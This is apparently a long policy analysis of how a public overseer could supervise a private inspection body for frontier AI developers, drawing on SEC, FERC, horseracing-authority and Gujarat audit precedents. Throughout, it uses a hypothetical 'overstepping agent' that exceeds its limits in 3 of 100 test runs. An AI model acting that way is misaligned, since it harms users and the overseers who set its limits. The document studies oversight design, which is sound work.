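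Suppose an industry inspection body proposes a rule that lets an AI agent fail up to 5 of 100 test runs, and the overseer thinks the limit should be 1. An overseer with the SEC's powers could change the limit to 1. It would have to publish the new text and its reasons, hear oral as well as written arguments, and explain its conclusions on any disputed facts. The new text would count as the inspection body's own rule.

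With FERC's powers, the overseer could reject the limit of 5 and order a new standard by a certain date. If the body then proposed a limit of 4, the overseer could reject that too. It could fine the body for defying an order, but it could not set the limit at 1 itself. Meanwhile, developers could release agents under the old limit or under none. A body that wanted to delay the new standard could keep submitting slightly different drafts.

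A reasonable argument for FERC's weaker power is that the engineers who run a grid know how its parts interact, so a regulator that wrote a standard without them might cause the failures it wanted to prevent. The argument applies fairly well to the design of AI tests, where the overseer could ask the industry body to repair a faulty method, but less well to deciding how many failures the public should accept. An AI overseer could therefore reasonably have FERC's power over test methods and the SEC's power over risk limits.

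FERC has somewhat more control over NERC's internal rules, such as its bylaws and procedures. It can propose changes to these itself and put them into effect after inviting comments. Control over procedure matters because a body can weaken a strict standard by inspecting rarely or badly. An overseer's power to rewrite rules also affects whether a delegation is constitutional, a question American courts have considered in litigation over a private horseracing authority.

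### How often agencies use these powers

Approving rules is the most routine of an overseer's stronger powers. An SEC (2025) list for 18 December 2025 included two proposed rules from one stock exchange that were awaiting a decision and one from another exchange that had taken effect on filing. The third rule was numbered 2025-167, which suggests that its exchange had filed about 167 rule changes that year. An AI body with a handful of members would file far fewer, but it might need to revise its tests whenever models improved.

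Reviews of private bodies' decisions are much rarer. The SEC reports having 36 such matters before it in the six months to March 2026, after 39 and 35 in the two previous half-years. These figures cover all the self-regulatory organisations it supervises. Some cases are probably counted more than once, since a case can last longer than six months, and the figures do not show how often the SEC changed the result. Under its rules, the SEC should ordinarily decide within eight months after the parties finish submitting their arguments, or within ten months in a complex case. An appeal that takes this long would be of little help to a developer that wants to release a model quickly.

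A standard that FERC orders can also take months to complete. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on protecting important substations from physical attack. NERC filed one in May, but FERC did not approve it until November, more than eight months after the order. One standard on an urgent subject is little evidence of the average time, but the case shows that a deadline for the private body does not guarantee a quick decision by the overseer.

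### The invented case, day by day

The table below shows the case of the overstepping agent from the day of the inspector's finding until after the planned release date, day 30. In this scenario, no existing rule covers the 3 failures in 100 test runs, the inspector reports them at once and everybody works quickly.

| Day | Overseer with the SEC's powers | Overseer with FERC's powers |
|---|---|---|
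| 0 | The inspector reports the 3 failures | The inspector reports the 3 failures |
| 1 | The industry body files a rule against releasing an agent that fails more than 1 of 100 test runs | The overseer orders the industry body to submit a standard within 14 days |
| 3 | The overseer publishes the rule and invites comments | The body consults developers and the public |
| 15 | The overseer is still considering comments | The body submits the standard, and the overseer invites comments |
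| 30 | The developer releases the agent | The developer releases the agent, unless the overseer has rushed through both the standard and an order to comply |
| 33 | The overseer reaches the first day on which it can normally approve the rule | The overseer still has no deadline |
| 48 | If the overseer has done nothing, the rule takes effect | If the overseer has done nothing, there is still no standard |

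An overseer with the SEC's powers could act faster, so a binding limit could exist well before the release. The overseer could approve the rule before day 33 if it had good cause and published its reason. If the industry body instead presented the limit as an interpretation of an existing duty, such as a general duty to release only safe models, the limit would take effect on day 1. If the statute allowed it, the overseer could also let a new rule take effect immediately to protect the public.

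Enforcing the limit before a release would be harder. Under section 19, the SEC can suspend or expel a member that "has willfully violated" the rules, and a developer that is only planning a release has not yet violated anything. If it went ahead on day 30, the industry body could punish it, but customers would already be using the agent. Many companies would obey the rule rather than risk expulsion, especially if they needed membership to operate, but a company racing a competitor might take the risk.

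The result changes if the limit of 1 failure in 100 was already in force when the inspection began. Under FERC's system, the industry body's own penalty would still come too late, because it could not take effect before day 31 even if the body could hold a hearing and file it on day 0. But the overseer could act on its own, because the developer would be about to break the standard. It could send notice on day 1, hold a hearing on day 12 and order the developer on day 20 to hold the release. Nothing in section 215 rules out this schedule, though the developer's lawyers would probably ask for more time.

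At that hearing, the developer could argue that 3 failures in 100 runs do not prove a failure rate above 1 percent. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, chance alone would produce 3 or more failures in about 8 percent of such tests, just above the 5 percent threshold that many scientists use. A tribunal that had to decide only whether the rate was more likely than not above 1 percent could still reasonably find against the developer. The rule's author could avoid most of this dispute by setting the limit on the test result instead of the underlying rate. The overseer would then need to prove only that the inspector ran the test properly and counted 3 failures.

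Of the two systems, only FERC's includes a direct order that could reliably stop the release, and that order works only if someone has already written the standard. The SEC and FERC have faster tools in other parts of their statutes. Both can ask a court for an injunction, and the SEC can issue certain emergency and temporary orders. A legislature that copied only the provisions on supervising FINRA or NERC would omit those tools.

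### What an AI statute would need to add

The most obvious addition is an emergency order that binds the developer directly. Congress created a similar power for the electricity system in 2015, in section 215A of the Federal Power Act. The president must first identify in writing a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack or the imminent danger of one. The energy secretary can then order NERC or any operator of critical equipment to take emergency measures, with or without notice or a hearing. Each order expires within 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president confirms in writing that the need continues. The president must also notify Congress of each written directive and its justification.

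An operator does not violate the ordinary reliability standards by following the order, even if the order conflicts with them. A developer would need similar protection if an order to withdraw a model forced it to break another safety rule.

The choice of who declares the emergency needs more care in AI. The government imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic and obtained significant changes to an OpenAI model before its release. Claims Journal reported that both companies called these actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. An AI statute could give the decision to the independent overseer, require it to name the test result or incident that justifies the order, and limit the order to what that problem requires. For the overstepping agent, this might mean delaying its release without restricting the developer's other models. The FRONTIER Act, the House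 bill that would license private assessors, also contains emergency powers.

A 15-day limit would fit the invented case if the overseer timed the order well. An order issued on day 0 would expire on day 15, before the release it was meant to prevent. An order issued on day 29 would last until day 44, leaving two weeks for a hearing. A simpler rule would end the order a fixed period after the planned release date. The standard of proof could then rise with time, from reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach for the first 15 days to a finding after a hearing for anything longer.

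An emergency order still depends on an overseer willing to issue it, so the statute needs a default for when the overseer does not act. One option is to bar every release until the overseer approves it. This protects the public if the overseer is slow or timid, but it also lets the overseer block a model without giving a reason, by failing to decide. A hostile government could do the same by leaving the overseer without enough members to vote.

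A better default would depend on the inspector's finding. If the inspector found nothing serious, the developer could release the model on day 30 unless the overseer objected. If the inspector reported a serious failure, the developer would have to wait for the overseer's decision. After perhaps 15 more days, the developer could ask a court to order the overseer to decide, but the court could not approve the model itself. Most releases would then go ahead without delay, and the delays would fall on models in which someone had found a problem. This default would also increase the pressure on the inspector to report nothing serious, which is another reason for the overseer to see the raw results.

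Such a default could not work while participation was voluntary, because a developer could withdraw its model from review. Demis Hassabis's plan for a frontier AI standards body would start with voluntary review and make it a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The statute would have to prevent such withdrawals before anyone relied on the 30-day review to stop a dangerous release.

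Developers could also shorten the review by submitting incomplete material. Securities law offers a partial solution, which is to treat a rejected filing as never received. The SEC can reject a badly prepared filing within 7 business days, or within 21 days if it has promptly told the filer that the proposal is unusually long and complex or raises novel issues. An AI overseer could similarly start the 30 days only once it had complete records and working access to the model. A major change to the model during the review would restart the 30 days.

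Finally, the statute should correct the weaknesses in the older systems that appear even when there is no deadline. The inspector's duty to report serious results should apply whether or not they breach an existing standard. The overseer should be able to review decisions to clear a model as well as to punish a developer. Its orders should also cover internal use, because otherwise a developer could cancel the release of the overstepping agent and immediately use it on its own systems.

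## Keeping the delegation lawful

If the overseer stops a release, the developer may well go to court. It could argue that Congress had no right to give a private inspector so much power, or that its competitors run the inspector as a cartel. A statute can deal with both complaints, but some clauses that make delegation quick and cheap also make it easier to challenge.

### The rule against private government power

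The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Courts have concluded that the federal government cannot hand either power to a private body, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Two Supreme Court cases about coal mining show what the doctrine forbids and what it allows.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court considered a statute that let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including companies that had not agreed to them. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they bound.

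Congress then tried a different design, in which local boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the US government, explains that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission decided the prices.

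The test is therefore whether the private body is subordinate to a public one. If frontier developers could vote to bind every company to a limit of 3 failures in 100 test runs, they would be like the producers in *Carter Coal*. If they could only propose the limit to an overseer that was free to change it, they would be like the boards in *Sunshine Anthracite*. The coal cases offer much less guidance on inspections and punishments, where courts now disagree.

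### The horseracing authority

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine governors come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, oversees the Authority. Congress modelled the arrangement on the SEC's supervision of FINRA but did not give the FTC the power to change the Authority's rules, as the SEC can change FINRA's.

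Under the original statute, the FTC had 60 days to decide on each rule the authority proposed. It had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it considered unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that this arrangement was unconstitutional because it put the private body above the agency.

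Congress quickly amended the statute so that the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

The dispute then moved to enforcement. The authority and its contractor can investigate a trainer, search a barn, bring a charge and impose a fine before the FTC has any say. The FTC can review the fine afterwards, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that this arrangement made the private body the real enforcer. He compared it to a city that lets a group of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later.

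One of his examples was a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. The judge who gave this example also pointed out that many people settle, so the FTC may never consider their cases.

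The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to control enforcement as tightly as it liked. That power was enough to defeat a "facial" challenge, which claims that a statute is invalid in all its applications. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had given the enforcement powers to the authority, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute by making a rule.

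### The Supreme Court's remand and its aftermath

In October 2024 the Supreme Court kept the system running by suspending an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's enforcement ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024). In June 2025 it set aside the appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

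That case concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a telephone subsidy fund. The company forecasts how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the forecasts to set the contributions carriers must pay. The company made no policy and was, in the Supreme Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". The Court approved the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, could revise its forecasts and made the final decision.

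The Sixth Circuit then upheld the horseracing statute again on 17 December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck down its enforcement provisions on 11 June 2026. The Eighth Circuit had agreed with the Sixth in 2024 but had not ruled again by July 2026. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the statute stayed in force in that circuit except in Louisiana, where FBT Gibbons reports a separate bar.

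Meanwhile the FTC tried to fix the weakness. In December 2025 it approved a rule requiring the authority to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena, which is a compulsory demand for evidence, or filing a civil suit. In August 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Sauer and colleagues added that the authority had never issued a subpoena or filed a civil suit. A Supreme Court ruling on the question would matter at least as much for AI inspection as for horse racing.

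### Applying the test to an AI inspector

The SEC can rewrite a rule, while FERC can only send it back, and this difference now bears on whether the delegation is constitutional. FERC's model is probably lawful, because a standard has no force until FERC approves it and FERC can reject one on policy grounds. The SEC's model is safer, because the first horseracing statute was held unconstitutional for not giving the agency the power to rewrite rules.

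A rule can be lawful even if it takes effect when the overseer does nothing. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's regulations treated the company's forecasts as approved if the FCC did not act within 14 days. But using the same mechanism to limit what an AI company may release would be a bolder step than using it to approve a forecast.

Inspection is more open to legal challenge than rulemaking because the Fifth Circuit counts investigating, searching and demanding records as executive acts, and these make up much of an inspector's ordinary work. The safest response is for the overseer to approve a schedule of inspections in advance, sign any compulsory demand for records and file any lawsuit itself. The Fifth Circuit has not said whether approving a whole year's schedule would be enough. If it required separate approval for every visit, private inspection would lose much of its speed.

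The government's brief makes an argument that suits AI testing well. If the horseracing authority decides from a video that a jockey struck a horse too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so in practice the authority has only made a recommendation. Similarly, if the inspector keeps full logs of the 100 test runs of the overstepping agent, the overseer can replay the 3 failures, but nobody can replay an unannounced search of a developer's offices.

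Voluntary membership would avoid much of the legal difficulty, since a developer that can leave has agreed to the inspector's terms. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. The article suggests starting voluntarily and calls compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge". A voluntary start would allow time to develop the tests, but the legal problem would return as soon as developers could no longer leave.

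Congress could also follow the securities statutes more closely. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the horseracing authority from FINRA because the SEC can itself investigate and sue brokers, remove FINRA's directors and withdraw FINRA's recognition, while the FTC had no equivalent powers. But the judges expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional, and they noted that the older rulings in its favour had not considered whether a private body can hold executive power. An exact copy of FINRA might therefore still face a challenge.

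### Expelling a company before public review

FINRA has already lost part of such a challenge. In 2023 it began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage it accused of repeatedly breaking an earlier order. A broker can hardly do business with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, so expulsion would probably have closed the firm before the SEC could hear its appeal.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that Alpine was likely to win on this point. The court let FINRA continue its proceeding but barred it from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. One of the three judges would have stopped the proceeding altogether. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

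The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It did not stop FINRA from inspecting or fining its members, and the court did not finally decide whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute in August, still relies on this preliminary decision and mentions no later judgment.

For a frontier developer, losing its registration could be as serious as expulsion was for Alpine. An order to hold a major release could be just as serious, since the developer might lose its lead over rivals in a delay of a few months. *Alpine* therefore adds a constitutional reason for leaving both decisions to the overseer. The overseer would also need the power to issue emergency orders, because a review as slow as the SEC's would take too long when a model is dangerous.

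### Who appoints the inspectors

Another constitutional objection applies even to a closely supervised inspector. The Appointments Clause requires the president, with the Senate's consent, to appoint officers of the United States, though Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without any such appointment, and that an AI version would be too. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

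The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument as applied to the horseracing authority. It held that the clause does not cover the authority's directors because, under Supreme Court precedent, the authority is private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the test should be the power a person holds, since otherwise the government could escape constitutional limits by handing its work to a corporation. This objection has some force, but judges may be cautious about accepting it fully because doing so would threaten FINRA and many similar bodies.

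Satisfying one doctrine can create a problem under the other. Government control over the board helps to show that the body is subordinate, as it did in *Consumers' Research*. But a body that the government creates and whose board it permanently controls may count as part of the government, in which case the Appointments Clause applies. Congress can solve this by explicitly choosing either to leave the board private and reserve binding decisions for public officials, or to have the overseer appoint the board, as the SEC does with the PCAOB.

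In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court let the SEC keep appointing the PCAOB's members but struck down the limits on removing them, because the SEC's commissioners were themselves understood to be protected from removal. If an overseer appointed an AI board's members in the same way, it would have to be able to dismiss them freely, and the board would lose some of the independence that people want from an expert body.

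### Frazier's argument for delegation

These legal risks are worth taking only if private inspection offers something that a public agency can't. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines the question in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). His abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists five premises for delegating to private experts. He considers the argument serious but incomplete.

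His first premise is that government knows less about AI than the developers do. This is true of most agencies. But the abstract's evidence of dangerous behaviour by frontier models comes from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, so a state can evidently acquire some expertise by paying for it. The premise is stronger for a developer's internal systems, which an outsider needs time to learn.

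The second argument is that public regulation moves too slowly for AI, or that officials apply it arbitrarily. Frazier's own Cato Institute essay gives the best reply on speed. The more power a private body has, the more public approvals, hearings and appeals the Constitution requires, and these bring back the delay that delegation was meant to avoid. As for arbitrariness, officials imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic without a statute designed for AI. Clear legal triggers would restrain a public agency as well as a private one.

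Frazier's third premise is that the science of testing AI needs much more investment, and his fourth is that government institutions are poorly suited to research on that scale. Nobody disputes the need for better tests, but a levy on developers could pay for a public laboratory, and the US National Laboratories already run large, secret research programmes. An industry research centre could improve the tests without any legal power over companies, so neither premise establishes who should punish a developer.

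The last premise is that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government. But they may distrust an evaluator that American companies pay for. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He runs a competitor, so he has an interest in saying this, but foreign governments may share his suspicion. Australia is planning its own regulator.

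Together, the premises make a good case for letting private bodies test AI systems but a weak one for letting them coerce developers. Frazier's essay divides authority in a similar way. He would leave research, technical standards and audits to private bodies. A federal agency would decide whether to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect.

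He also warns that self-regulation tends to become public regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas described government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges took the lead. Gaps emerged in the exchanges' self-regulation, and in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over them.

Frazier would try to avoid a repeat by creating several specialised bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cybersecurity, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. Specialised inspectors would probably run better tests, but someone would still need to examine the company as a whole.

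### When competitors agree on safety rules

Constitutional law limits the powers government can delegate to an industry body, and competition law limits what the companies can do together even if government delegates nothing. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of others.

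Developers are unlikely to have much antitrust trouble if they share a method for testing agents, but if they agree to release no new models before spring, they have restricted supply, even if they did it for safety. Le360 reports that the body Demis Hassabis proposed could start a coordinated slowdown if understanding of AI's risks fell behind AI's progress. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised the prospect of an AI cartel and urged each company to act alone, even if that meant slowing down by itself.

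Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers defending a joint slowdown would have to make a very similar argument, that racing one another makes AI dangerous.

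Standards bodies have more freedom. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard, and the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 confirms this approach. A standards body that notifies the government of its work also faces only actual damages, instead of the triple damages normal in antitrust cases. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

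Those companies can be liable if they manipulate the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from an antitrust claim. Large AI developers would run a similar risk if they voted, without a good technical reason, for a safety test that open models could not pass.

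OpenAI says that coordination on safety needs no waiver from competition law. Le360 reports the opposite view, that even a body created by the industry alone would need legislation. The two views are closer when different kinds of coordination are considered separately. OpenAI's position is reasonable for sharing test methods or warnings about a vulnerability, but much harder to defend for a joint decision to withhold models or to shut out a company that fails the shared test.

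### Immunity through public supervision

A state government can shield an industry body from federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates has no immunity unless the state actively supervises it. The case arose after North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening.

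Active supervision means that an official with no stake in the market reviews the substance of a decision and can veto or change it. An unused power is not enough, although the FTC's unused power over the horseracing authority's enforcement was enough to defeat the facial challenge in the Sixth Circuit. If California or Illinois put developers' employees in control of an inspection board, a state official would need to review the substance of each decision that hurt a competitor.

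Congress can write an antitrust exemption for a federal body into the statute. Courts can also infer one when antitrust law would conflict with a regulatory scheme, but they do so reluctantly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without telling him why. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done.

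By contrast, the Supreme Court barred a competition-law suit against investment banks in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), which concerned their joint conduct in selling new shares. The SEC was using its authority to supervise that conduct, and courts applying competition law might have punished what securities law allowed. If an AI statute did not address competition law, developers would have to guess which of these cases theirs resembled. An express exemption would be clearer, provided it covered only rules and decisions that the overseer had approved.

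### The limit in EU law

The European Union has its own limit on delegation, set by *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had delegated the management of a scrap-metal fund to two private-law bodies. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, subject to strict review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy. The institution also may not give a private body freer powers than it has itself, for instance by excusing it from giving reasons. An EU industry inspector could therefore count an agent's failures against a published limit, but the European Commission would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2014 the Court applied the doctrine less strictly to the EU's financial markets agency, but that agency is a public body, so the decision gives weaker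 support for delegating to a private inspector.

### A checklist for the statute

The clauses below follow the stricter reading where courts disagree, so some may prove unnecessary if the Supreme Court sides with the Sixth Circuit.

| Body of law | Clauses to include |
|---|---|
| Private nondelegation, rules | The overseer can approve, reject or rewrite any rule on policy grounds, and has time to do so before the rule takes effect |
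| Private nondelegation, enforcement | The overseer approves inspection schedules, compulsory demands and penalties in advance; it can investigate by itself, stop a case, remove directors and replace the body; only the overseer can sue |
| Expulsion, following *Alpine* | No loss of registration or hold on a release takes effect on the industry body's word alone; the overseer reviews the merits first, by a fixed deadline |
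| Appointments Clause | Properly appointed officials make the binding decisions; if the overseer appoints the industry body's board, it can also dismiss the members freely |
| Due process | Most board members have no financial interest in any developer; members with a conflict withdraw; a developer gets notice and a hearing |
| Federal competition law | An express exemption covers listed safety activities that the overseer has approved, and excludes agreements on prices, customers and pay |
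| State-created bodies | A state official with no stake in the market reviews the substance of each decision that restricts competition and can veto or change it |
| EU law, following *Meroni* | The law defines each delegated task and sets objective criteria; the industry body gives reasons; the public institution keeps the policy choices; courts can review the results |

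## Separating the inspector from the firms that pay for it

Even if a statute requires most of the inspector's board to have no financial interest in any developer, developers may still find ways to control the inspector. They could choose who inspects them, threaten the inspector's income or offer its staff better jobs. Credit ratings and pollution audits both show the risk of letting a company pick and pay the people who check it.

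### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Under the "issuer-pays" model, the company or bank that sells a bond chooses the agency and pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. The seller can approach several agencies and hire the one that offers the best rating, so a strict agency loses business to a lenient one.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages and other debts into complicated securities, and credit rating agencies gave top grades to many that later lost most of their value. Poor statistical models were partly to blame, so it is hard to say how much harm came from having issuers pay for ratings. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that point to a conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang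 found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and sellers still generally choose the agency that rates their securities. A private AI assessor would be in a weaker position than a rating agency, because it might have only six possible customers.

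### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

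Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
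- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the colleges' readings closely. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the plants still under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, whereas the colleges found 59 percent over. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

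The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Limiting the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

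The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. These plants had the most reason to act, since the pollution board rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. Honest inspection of AI developers would similarly achieve little if the overseer did not act on the findings.

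The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for reliable results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

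### What carries over to a handful of developers

Taking the choice of inspector away from the company is the change that carries over best. Assigning inspectors by lottery adds less with six developers than with hundreds of plants, but a developer still could not dismiss a strict inspector or reward a lenient one. The public overseer could make the assignments, or approve a list that the industry body draws up at random. Removing the company's choice matters most if several private assessors compete for work. If one industry body employs all the inspectors, developers cannot choose between competing assessors, but they can still ask that body for a friendlier team.

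Assignments should probably last longer than the one year common in pollution audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and a frontier developer's internal systems are complicated. With a team of nine inspectors, the industry body could replace three each year. No inspector would stay more than three years, and six would already know the developer at each changeover.

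Rotation is a weak protection by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in place when auditors were falsifying reports, and it did not prevent this because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. American lawmakers considered compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, with support from three former SEC chairmen, but did not adopt it.

Inspectors of AI developers can also be paid from a central pool, as in Gujarat. However, the researchers raised the money there, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the inspected companies. Six developers paying into a pool could not bargain separately with their inspectors, but they could lobby together for a smaller inspection budget.

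The overseer could also repeat whole inspections, but repeating 20 percent of them would cover only about one of six developers a year. It would do better to repeat parts of every inspection, for example by rerunning some of the 100 tasks on a saved copy of the overstepping agent and checking whether the results are similar. It should also be suspicious if the limit is 1 failure in 100 and inspectors keep reporting exactly 1.

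Paying inspectors for accuracy is the hardest change to copy. It works when a second measurement provides a reasonably good answer to check against, as it might for a count of failed tasks. No such answer exists for whether a developer's managers take safety seriously, and if the bonus depends on agreement, an inspector could lose it for finding something the second team missed.

### Who pays, and how much

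A developer could pay a fee for each inspection or a regular, compulsory levy. Fees are simple, but they tie the inspector's income to which developers it inspects and how often. An inspector that kept a developer's model off the market might lose the fees for inspecting the next version. A levy avoids this because the developer owes the same amount whatever the inspector finds.

The Washington Examiner article points out that a levy would also free the inspector from annual government appropriations, but someone still has to approve the inspector's budget. The SEC's cut to the PCAOB's 2026 budget shows that an overseer can shrink an inspector that has its own source of income.

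The size of the levy depends mainly on staff costs. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. If the industry body employed 100 of them as inspectors, along with 100 other staff at $300,000 each, and spent $70 million on computing, secure offices and travel, its budget would be $200 million a year, a little over half the PCAOB's.

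Suppose also that six developers together earn $150 billion a year from AI. A levy of about 0.13 percent of that revenue would cover the budget. The table divides the cost in proportion to revenue, then shows the effect of capping each company's share at a quarter of the budget. All the figures are invented except engineers' pay.

| Developer | AI revenue | Levy by revenue | Share of budget | Levy with a 25 percent cap |
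|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $80 million | 40% | $50 million |
| B | $50 billion | $67 million | 33% | $50 million |
| C | $20 billion | $27 million | 13% | $50 million |
| D | $10 billion | $13 million | 7% | $25 million |
| E | $6 billion | $8 million | 4% | $15 million |
| F | $4 billion | $5 million | 3% | $10 million |

Without the cap, A supplies 40 percent of the money, and A and B together supply almost three quarters. The cap reduces A's influence but makes smaller companies pay more. F would pay 0.25 percent of its revenue, three times A's rate, which would give the largest developers a competitive advantage. If the government covered the gap instead, it would pay about $47 million a year, and the smaller companies would pay no more than before.

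Providing a large share of the inspector's funding gives a company the most dangerous influence when it can withhold the money. If the levy is a legal debt, Company A cannot threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a finding, though it might delay payment by going to court. A reserve of $100 million would replace Company A's contribution for 15 months.

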